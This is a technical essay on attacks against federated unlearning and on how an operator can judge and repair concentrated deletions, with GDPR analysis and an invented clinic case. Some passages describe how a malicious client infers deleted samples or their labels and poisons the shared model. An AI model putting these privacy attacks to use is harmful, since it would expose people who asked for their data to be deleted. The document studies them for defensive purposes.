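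Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, study a client that resents a deletion, perhaps because it interrupted training or made the model worse. The client simulates deletions locally and trains a classifier to tell whether a sample was deleted, kept or never used, based on the outputs of the models before and after the deletion. The classifier was 62.5% to 80.4% accurate across four datasets. On every dataset, accuracy was highest after full retraining, possibly because exact removal leaves the clearest difference between the two models.

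On two of the datasets, which record people's shopping and the places they visited, the client then generated samples resembling the deleted ones and trained the shared model to misclassify them. Accuracy on the departed client's data fell by a further 4.5 to 12.7 points, while test accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 3.4 points.

Retaliation like this could make an honest deletion look like a class-targeted attack. If a departing clinic specialised in one cancer, a resentful client could lower accuracy on that cancer, and the operator might blame the clinic. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, the attacker waits until it has received the unlearned model, so a server can separate the two causes by saving and testing the model after retraining but before any further rounds.

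A client can learn more precise information from the kind of server studied in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning*. All clients share a fixed network that extracts features, and the server keeps two running totals. The matrix $S$ adds up products between features, and $G$ adds up products between features and labels, with one column per class. After each change, the server sends out the classifier

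$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} G,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. Deleting samples of one class changes only that class's column of $G$. By watching how $W$ responds to its own additions, a malicious client can solve for both totals. It does this before and after another client's deletion, and the difference reveals the deleted class.

With 512 features and ten classes, this takes at least 52 responses each time. Using 104 batches of its own images, the attacker identified the labels of all 1,000 single deletions tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It could also reverse a deletion by resubmitting the recovered totals.

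Rounding the classifier to 32-bit precision changed none of the 10,000 test predictions, but it cut label recovery to 9.8% on MNIST, about the level of chance, and to 36.6% on CIFAR-10. When the client deleted a whole class, the attacker still recovered that class's column of $G$ with an average error of about 1.3% on MNIST and 0.1% on CIFAR-10. This supports the idea that a little noise can hide a single deletion without hiding a large one. Rounding isn't reliable protection, though, because an attacker who submitted artificial totals instead of real images still identified at least 92 of 100 labels on each dataset.

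The attack also needs a period with no updates from other clients and a server that accepts the same samples more than once. Rejecting duplicates would block the version that uses the attacker's own images.

### Asking clients to report less

A server could ask clients to report labels in a limited form so that it doesn't have to infer them. The possible designs below are untested, and the specialist clinic's deletion serves as the example.

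| What clients report | What the server learns about the request | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label counts | 360 of the clinic's 360 cancer images | Which patients they show |
| Counts in broad bands | More than half of the clinic's cancer images | The exact number |
| A yes-or-no warning | Some class loses more than half of the clinic's samples | The class and the number |
| Class totals for the whole federation, through secure aggregation | Cancer images fall from 400 to 40 | Which client deleted them, if several requests arrive together |

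The federation's totals are probably the most useful, because the harm depends on how many samples remain. They protect a client's privacy only if the server handles several requests at once. Otherwise, the fall from 400 to 40 reveals exactly what the clinic deleted. The yes-or-no warning reveals the least but would also flag a small clinic that deletes two of its three images of a common class.

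A lying client can defeat all four. The client that deleted 200 images of one class could report 20 from each of its ten classes, or claim that the class makes up 99% of its data, to make the request look normal. It could answer "no" to the warning question or leave its contribution to the federation's total unchanged. Broad bands and yes-or-no answers make lying easier, because they leave fewer details to check.

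Clients could register each label along with the sample's hash before training. That would stop a client from inventing labels when it requests deletion, but an attacker who planned ahead could register its cancer images as moles and still train on them as cancers. The server couldn't detect the mismatch because it has no access to the images.

The server could compare the reported counts with the changes in the output layer. If a client reports deleting 20 images from each class but one class's bias changed far more than the rest, the report is suspect. To limit the loss of privacy, the server could do this only when a client's deletions total at least some minimum, such as 50 images. It should count all the client's requests together, or an attacker could split a large deletion to stay below the limit. Most patients who withdraw on their own would then never have their labels inferred.

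A system that stores running totals makes this kind of lie harder, because the server deletes data by subtracting the label totals the client reports. If an attacker reports its cancer images as moles, the server subtracts them from the mole column and leaves the cancer column unchanged. That would still corrupt the model, but the attacker couldn't remove the cancer images' label totals while hiding their class. The drawback is that every honest client also has to show the server which classes it is deleting.

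## Judging intent and restoring the class

An honest client could delete the same samples as an attacker, so a sharp fall in class accuracy after a concentrated deletion doesn't prove an attack. Evidence of motive has to come from outside the model and is usually too weak to show whether the deletion was an attack. An operator can restore the class's accuracy without knowing why the samples were deleted, and this is often a better use of time than investigating motive.

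### Honest reasons for a concentrated deletion

Some groups ask for deletion more often than others. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 44.4% of requests involving news sites concerned professional wrongdoing or crime. A classifier trained on such pages would lose mostly one kind of article. The paper also credits a 2023 fairness study with finding that wealthier and better-educated people request deletion more, but that study took the idea from earlier work and simulated the requests, so it is weak evidence of who actually asks.

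A specialised client can do the same thing by leaving, for example because it closes or a study ends.

People may also delete data together in protest. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) call this a data strike in *Data Leverage* and describe it as a way for the public to bargain with technology companies over matters such as privacy or profit sharing. One of their examples is a targeted strike, in which people try to make film recommendations worse for one genre but not the others.

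A targeted strike against a classifier would meet the definition of a class-targeted attack, but many people would still consider it a legitimate protest. So even with proof that a client meant to lower a class's accuracy, the operator would still have to decide how to treat the request.

A strike by deletion only works if the company also has to retrain or delete its models. Vincent and colleagues mention a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photographs and the facial recognition models trained on them.

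### How much damage an honest deletion can do

In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on three tables of personal records to predict income, bank customers' decisions and reoffending. They then deleted half the records from either the privileged or the unprivileged group, defined by sex, race or age, and retrained. Accuracy changed by less than 5%, and fairness changed only slightly.

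SISA, the sharded form of retraining, was also tested with the likely deleters placed in the same shards. It was the fairest method in nine of ten comparisons on one measure, the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Each group contained people with both labels, so the deletions didn't single out a class. Half of every group also remained.

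De Min and colleagues tested more concentrated deletions. They deleted 10%, 50% or 90% of the images in one group, defined by a label and another attribute, such as blond hair and being male. They then took a ResNet-18 pretrained on other photographs and trained it on the remaining images. The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after the deletion, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and group | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | Overall accuracy, 90% deleted |
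|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace (guessing age): African Americans aged 20–29 | 71.6 → 69.0 | 71.2 → 58.7 | 69.0 → 37.1 | 56.6 → 56.0 |
| CelebA (blond or not): blond men | 41.9 → 39.6 | 40.6 → 34.4 | 41.1 → 25.4 | 95.9 → 95.9 |
| Waterbirds (water or land bird): water birds shown on land | 57.6 → 57.4 | 56.6 → 49.4 | 55.9 → 41.7 | 86.5 → 84.3 |

The FairFace result looks like a successful attack, with a fall of 32 points in one group and 0.6 points overall. But De Min and colleagues picked the group at random and then sampled images from it, without choosing individual images to cause harm.

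The size of the group also mattered. When they deleted 90% of both the smallest and the largest group in CelebA, accuracy fell by about 20 points for blond men but only mildly for women without blond hair, who had made up 44% of the data. An honest deletion is therefore most likely to look like an attack when the class is rare, which is also when the operator is already most suspicious.

### What evidence of motive is worth

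To judge intent, an operator could look at when the deletion request came, whether it was repeated, who else made one and who stands to gain, but each kind of evidence also has an ordinary explanation.

| Evidence | What might suggest an attack | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The client asks soon after joining, or just before a rival product launches | A study ended, or many consents expired on one date |
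| Repetition | Small requests add up to most of a class | Patients withdraw one at a time |
| Coordination | Several clients delete the same class in one week | A news story, a change in the law or a strike |
| Gain | The client sells a competing model | Clients with valuable data often have their own products |

An attacker can avoid the first three by waiting, sending one request and acting alone. Coordination is also a poor sign of central planning, because a hashtag can be enough to organise a boycott, as Vincent and colleagues note.

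A client's gain from a deletion is harder to hide, and an operator can partly check for it by asking whether the client still uses the shared model. Vincent and colleagues expect data strikes to hurt the strikers most. Unless it had another model, the specialist clinic would likewise lose the most from its own deletion, because it sees more of the cancer than anyone else. But having another model doesn't prove malice. Vincent and colleagues also describe people giving their data to a competitor they would rather support, and a clinic may do this for good reasons.

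The signs are weak evidence even in combination. Suppose 1 in 100 concentrated deletions is an attack, and each of the four signs is three times as common in attacks as in honest requests. One sign raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 3%. All four raise it to 45% if they are independent, so the request is still more likely to be honest. The true figure would be lower because the signs tend to occur together. For example, a clinic that launches its own product would probably time its withdrawal to match the launch.

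### What the law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 17 ("Right to erasure") lets a person require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay on any of several grounds. Two of these are that the organisation no longer needs the data for their original purpose, and that the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. Neither ground depends on how the deletion affects a model.

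*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions to the right, including those for freedom of expression, legal obligations, tasks in the public interest and public health. There are also exceptions for legal claims and for archiving, research and statistics. The research exception in Article 17(3)(d) applies only to the extent that erasure would probably make the work's objectives impossible to achieve or "seriously impair" them.

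A class accuracy test could matter here because the research exception depends on harm, not motive. A fall in accuracy from 75% to 25% on a cancer might well count as serious impairment of a research project. The argument would be much weaker for a commercial product, which may not count as research. It is also unclear how the exception would apply when each patient's withdrawal does almost no harm but 360 withdrawals together do a lot.

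A requester's motive is relevant under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, which lets an organisation refuse a "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive" request, or charge a reasonable fee for it. The GDPR doesn't define either term, according to the National Law Review. DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026) explains that repetition is only one example of excess. (A DSAR is a person's request to see the data held about them.)

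The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that even a first request to see one's data can be excessive if the organisation demonstrates an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a compensation claim. A public record of many similar requests followed by claims can count as evidence of that intention. The case involved a man in Austria who signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked to see his data 13 days later, according to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026).

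The ruling concerns requests to see data, but Article 12(5) also covers erasure requests, so the reasoning probably extends to them. The standard would be hard to meet, however. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *When does a first DSAR become excessive?*, stresses that the organisation bears the burden of proof and that intent matters more than the number of requests. A striker who wants bargaining power usually also wants the data deleted, which is the purpose of the right to erasure. A 45% probability based on circumstantial signs would hardly demonstrate abuse.

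### Whose request is it?

The right to erasure belongs to the person the data describe, not to a clinic, so a clinic's contract with the federation normally governs its request to withdraw 360 images. The contract can require several months' notice, spread a large withdrawal over time or let the federation find replacements first. The server's operator has much more freedom to limit a clinic's request than a patient's.

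One message can contain both kinds of request. If 60 of the images come from patients who have withdrawn consent, the clinic is passing on their requests, and no contract between organisations can cancel their rights. The clinic may also have its own legal duty to stop sharing the rest. The operator should therefore ask how many samples fall under individual requests and why the clinic wants the others deleted, but it doesn't need the patients' names.

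The answers also give the operator a little evidence about motive. A client that refuses to give any reason for a contractual withdrawal is somewhat more suspicious, although its lawyers may have advised it to stay silent.

### Giving the remaining samples more weight

The cheapest repair is to retrain with more weight on what is left of the class. De Min and colleagues choose the weights so that every group makes up the same fraction of training as it did before the deletion. If $\nu_g$ is group $g$'s share of the original data and $\nu'_g$ its share of the remaining data, the chance of drawing a remaining sample $x_i$ from group $g(i)$ is

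$$P(x_i)=\frac{\alpha_{g(i)}}{\sum_j \alpha_{g(j)}},\qquad \alpha_g=\frac{\nu_g}{\nu'_g},$$

where the sum covers all remaining samples. In the clinics' case, 40 of 400 cancer images remain, so the model sees each of them ten times as often as an image of another lesion. The cancer is then 2% of training again.

This corrects for rarity and, in the two-class formula used earlier, completely cancels the factor $1-s$. It doesn't add examples, so the model may still learn the cancer's boundaries badly. The next table shows how many points of group accuracy were lost to plain retraining in De Min and colleagues' experiments, and how many the weights recovered.

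| Group | 50% deleted: lost, won back | 90% deleted: lost, won back |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29 | 12.5, 10.9 | 31.9, 16.8 |
| CelebA, blond men | 6.2, 6.9 | 15.7, 10.5 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 7.2, 2.2 | 14.2, 1.3 |

Reweighting worked well when many samples remained but barely worked on Waterbirds, where the 90% deletion cut the group from 56 images to about six. De Min and colleagues think the network overfitted, memorizing those few images instead of learning what they had in common.

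Reweighting can't help if no samples of the class remain, because there is nothing to apply the weight to, and the formula would divide by zero. The same is true of a variety within a class if all its samples are gone. For example, counting photographs of the cancer on pale skin ten times doesn't show the model what it looks like on dark skin.

The weights require no extra training if the server is retraining anyway, and De Min and colleagues didn't need to retune any settings. Overall accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original in all the tests above. They trained centrally, but in a federation each client could count a cancer image ten times, both in its own loss and in the sample total that sets the client's weight in the server's average. An image wrongly labelled as cancer would also count ten times.

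An operator could use the same Bayes formula to skip the retraining and multiply the finished model's odds for the cancer by ten. De Min and colleagues didn't test this, and it would also increase false alarms, but it would be quick to try.

De Min and colleagues compared their weights with group-DRO, a method that keeps adjusting the penalties during training to help whichever group is doing worst. After half of the group had been deleted, group-DRO reached 63.1% on blond men and 83.1% on water birds on land, far above the original 40.6% and 56.6%. They consider this a drawback because a large rise makes it hard to check that the model forgot anything, though an operator trying to protect a class might welcome the rise. On FairFace, which has many more groups, group-DRO did worse than plain retraining for the affected group, and overall accuracy fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

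MIU is a method for approximate unlearning that makes the network's features less informative about the group of each deleted sample while training on the reweighted remaining data. After the 90% deletion on FairFace, MIU had 63.5% accuracy on the group, compared with 53.9% for reweighted retraining. It also had 67.1% accuracy on the deleted images, compared with 53.6% for reweighted retraining, so some of its advantage may come from forgetting less.

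### Healing with spare samples

Jasiorski and colleagues suggest replacing each deleted sample with a similar one from a reserve. They call this healing, and it has four steps.

1. Before training, set some data aside as spares.
2. When someone requests a deletion, unlearn the sample.
3. Find the most similar spare, measured by pixels or by the features a network extracts, and reject it if it is too different.
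4. Train the model a little further on the remaining data and the chosen spares, then remove those spares from the reserve.

In another version, the operator finds a "twin" for each training sample in advance. This takes a lot of extra data, but the operator could limit it to the most important classes.

Jasiorski and colleagues held back 30% of each dataset as spare data, then repaired models that had been damaged when approximate unlearning methods removed the influence of 25 images. One CIFAR-10 model rose from 66.76% overall accuracy to 91.41% after three training passes through the remaining and spare data, slightly above a fully retrained model. Another rose from 80.33% to 91.21% with the remaining data alone and did worse when the spare data was added.

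Using similar spare images didn't always help either. The most badly damaged MNIST model started at 11.71% accuracy. After one pass, it reached 74.73% with similar images and 65.70% with random ones. After five passes, it reached 87.73% with similar images and 92.65% with random ones. Most of the recovery in these experiments seems to have come from ordinary further training, which repairs the damage done by the unlearning method.

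These results don't show whether healing can restore a class, because they measure overall accuracy, which retraining without the 25 images had barely lowered. Jasiorski and colleagues conclude that healing is especially useful with exact unlearning, but they only healed models that had undergone approximate unlearning.

A reserve taken from existing data also can't leave the class with more samples than it would have had without one. If all six clinics set aside 30% of their images, the model trains on about 280 cancer images instead of 400. When the specialist withdraws, it takes its reserved images too, and the other five clinics have 28 images in training and 12 in reserve. Healing brings the total to 40, the number that would have remained without a reserve. Accuracy appears to fall less only because the model was less accurate before the withdrawal.

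Holding data in reserve may noticeably lower accuracy from the start. The CIFAR-10 model scored 91.51% with 30% of the data held back, and an earlier model trained on all the data scored 95.27%, although the two experiments may have used different test images.

### Collecting new data

Adding new samples is the only way to restore a class that has none left, or to bring back a lost variety within it. In Dhasade and colleagues' experiment, clients recovered a deleted class by training on it again, but they used the original data, so the result probably overstates how well new samples would work.

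Collecting more cancer images may be slow. The five remaining clinics have 40 cancer images among 15,000. At that rate, they would need another 135,000 images, nine times their current total, to find 360 more cancers. Recruiting another specialist is far more realistic.

The federation can benefit without replacing all 360 images. Adding 120 would bring the class to 160, four times the 40 that remained, which should roughly halve the sampling error. The weight on each image would drop from 10 to 2.5, reducing the risk of overfitting. The new images should cover the same scanners and patients as the old ones, and the operator needs separate images of the same kinds for testing.

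### Does replacement undo the deletion?

Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that healing is paradoxical, because the operator removes a sample and then adds one chosen for its similarity, which restores some of what the model had learned. They also discuss cases where the unlearning would be only apparent, to satisfy a formal requirement.

*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) supports the concern. It tested unlearning on four datasets built to contain samples similar to the deleted ones. With many methods, a deleted sample still influenced the model through the similar samples. Even retraining from scratch worked less well than one might expect.

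How seriously replacement data undermines a deletion request depends on what the requester is owed. If the replacement is another photograph of the same patient's lesion, the operator has effectively undone the deletion. If it shows a different patient who has agreed to its use, the model learns about the disease from someone else's data. The first patient asked for their own data to be removed, which doesn't require the operator to stop training the model to recognize that cancer.

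De Min and colleagues' results suggest that a model can forget individual images while keeping its general knowledge. Before the 50% deletion on FairFace, the model correctly classified 79.0% of the images to be deleted and 71.2% of test images from the same group. The gap of almost eight points probably reflects memorisation. After reweighted retraining, the figures were 69.3% and 69.6%, so the model was about as accurate on the deleted images as on images it had never been trained on.

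If the operator chooses each replacement for its similarity to a deleted sample, the choice depends on data the operator was supposed to forget. A federation can avoid this by recruiting patients for the class as a whole. It should also check that data from patients who withdrew doesn't re-enter through another clinic.

Replacing the deleted data takes away a striker's leverage. This may be lawful but still unwelcome, and an operator facing a real strike might do better to negotiate.

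### Relying less on one client

A federation can limit the damage in advance by capping the share of any class that comes from one client. The two-class formula predicts that a class easily confused with its neighbour loses about 5 points of accuracy from becoming rarer when a client deletes 30% of its examples, and about 10 points when a client deletes 50%. Huang and colleagues found that one client's deletion had little effect in their digit task, which they attribute to the similarity of the clients' data.

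If the other clients hold $r$ samples of the class, a cap of $c$ lets one client contribute at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\,r.$$

A cap does little harm to a common class. If one client has 3,000 images and the others have 2,000, a 50% cap leaves out 1,000 of the 5,000. For the rare cancer, the same cap would let the specialist contribute only 40 of its 360 images. The federation would discard 320 cancer images to guard against losing them later, and so do much of the damage the attacker wants. For rare classes, it makes more sense to keep all the images and treat 50% as a warning level. When one client's share passes it, the federation starts looking for another source and writes a notice period into that client's contract.

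The unlearning method also matters, because some methods do harm that no cap on class share can prevent. Huang and colleagues also tried zeroing the neurons that responded most to class 0. In the digit task, this reduced accuracy on zeros to 0% at all nine clients, although only one had requested unlearning, and lowered overall accuracy by about 7 points.

### Releasing or holding back the model

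A server that detects a real drop in the class's accuracy should hold back the new model while it tries a repair. This usually means keeping the old model in service, which still contains what it learned from the deleted samples. The hold therefore needs a deadline, and a shorter one when patients have exercised a legal right to deletion. The following rules are one possible policy, where $\Delta$ is again the smallest accuracy loss that would matter in use.

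| Result for the class after repair | Decision |
|---|---|
| The test shows that any fall is smaller than $\Delta$ | Release |
| There are too few test images to tell | Release with the class marked as unverified, or hold if a missed case could be fatal |
| The fall is larger than $\Delta$, but users have another way to catch the class | Release with a specific warning |
| The fall is larger than $\Delta$, and they have no other way | Withdraw the model from any use that depends on the class |

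The warning should be about the model's "mole" results. After the specialist's deletion, the share of lesions labelled "mole" that were actually cancers rose from 0.6% to 2.1%. A "cancer" result was about as trustworthy as before, with 10 of 17 correct compared with 30 of 54 before the deletion. A notice that the model is "less accurate on this cancer" could therefore lead a doctor to distrust the "cancer" results instead. It would be clearer to say that a "mole" result no longer rules out the cancer as reliably.

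### One case from alarm to decision

In this invented continuation of the clinics' case, the retrained model recognises 10 of 40 cancers, down from 30. The operator retrains with a different seed, and that model recognises 11. Models retrained after random deletions of 360 of the clinic's images recognise between 28 and 31. The fall was therefore caused by which images were deleted, rather than by the seed or the number deleted. The operator holds back the new model for at most two weeks.

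The operator then asks the clinic about the request. The clinic replies that 60 images belong to patients who have withdrawn consent. It is withdrawing the other 300 because a research agreement has ended, and it has also started selling its own diagnostic tool. The timing fits the end of the agreement and the product launch equally well. The operator records both facts and makes no finding about intent, because none of its possible next steps depends on intent.

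The operator immediately deletes the patients' 60 images and retrains. The class still has 340 images, and the two-class formula predicts a loss of only about 2 points. The contract requires six months' notice for the other 300, and the clinic confirms that it may lawfully keep sharing them during that time. The model passes its test, and the operator releases it within the two weeks.

Without that clause, all 360 images would have been deleted immediately. In De Min and colleagues' 90% deletions, reweighting recovered between 9% and 67% of the loss. The same range here would mean recognising 12 to 23 of the 40 cancers, still well short of 30.

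During the notice period, the federation recruits a hospital with 120 images of the cancer. Once the specialist's last images are gone, the operator retrains on the 160 that remain, counting each one 2.5 times. Over several seeds, the new models recognise an average of 26 of the 40 test cancers. This is a fall of ten points, twice the $\Delta$ of five that the operator had set.

The old model can't stay in service because the notice period is over. The clinics have dermatologists, so the operator releases the new model with a warning on "mole" results and has a specialist review every lesion with a cancer probability above 5%. The operator keeps recruiting and adds a notice period to the new hospital's contract, because that hospital now holds 75% of the class.
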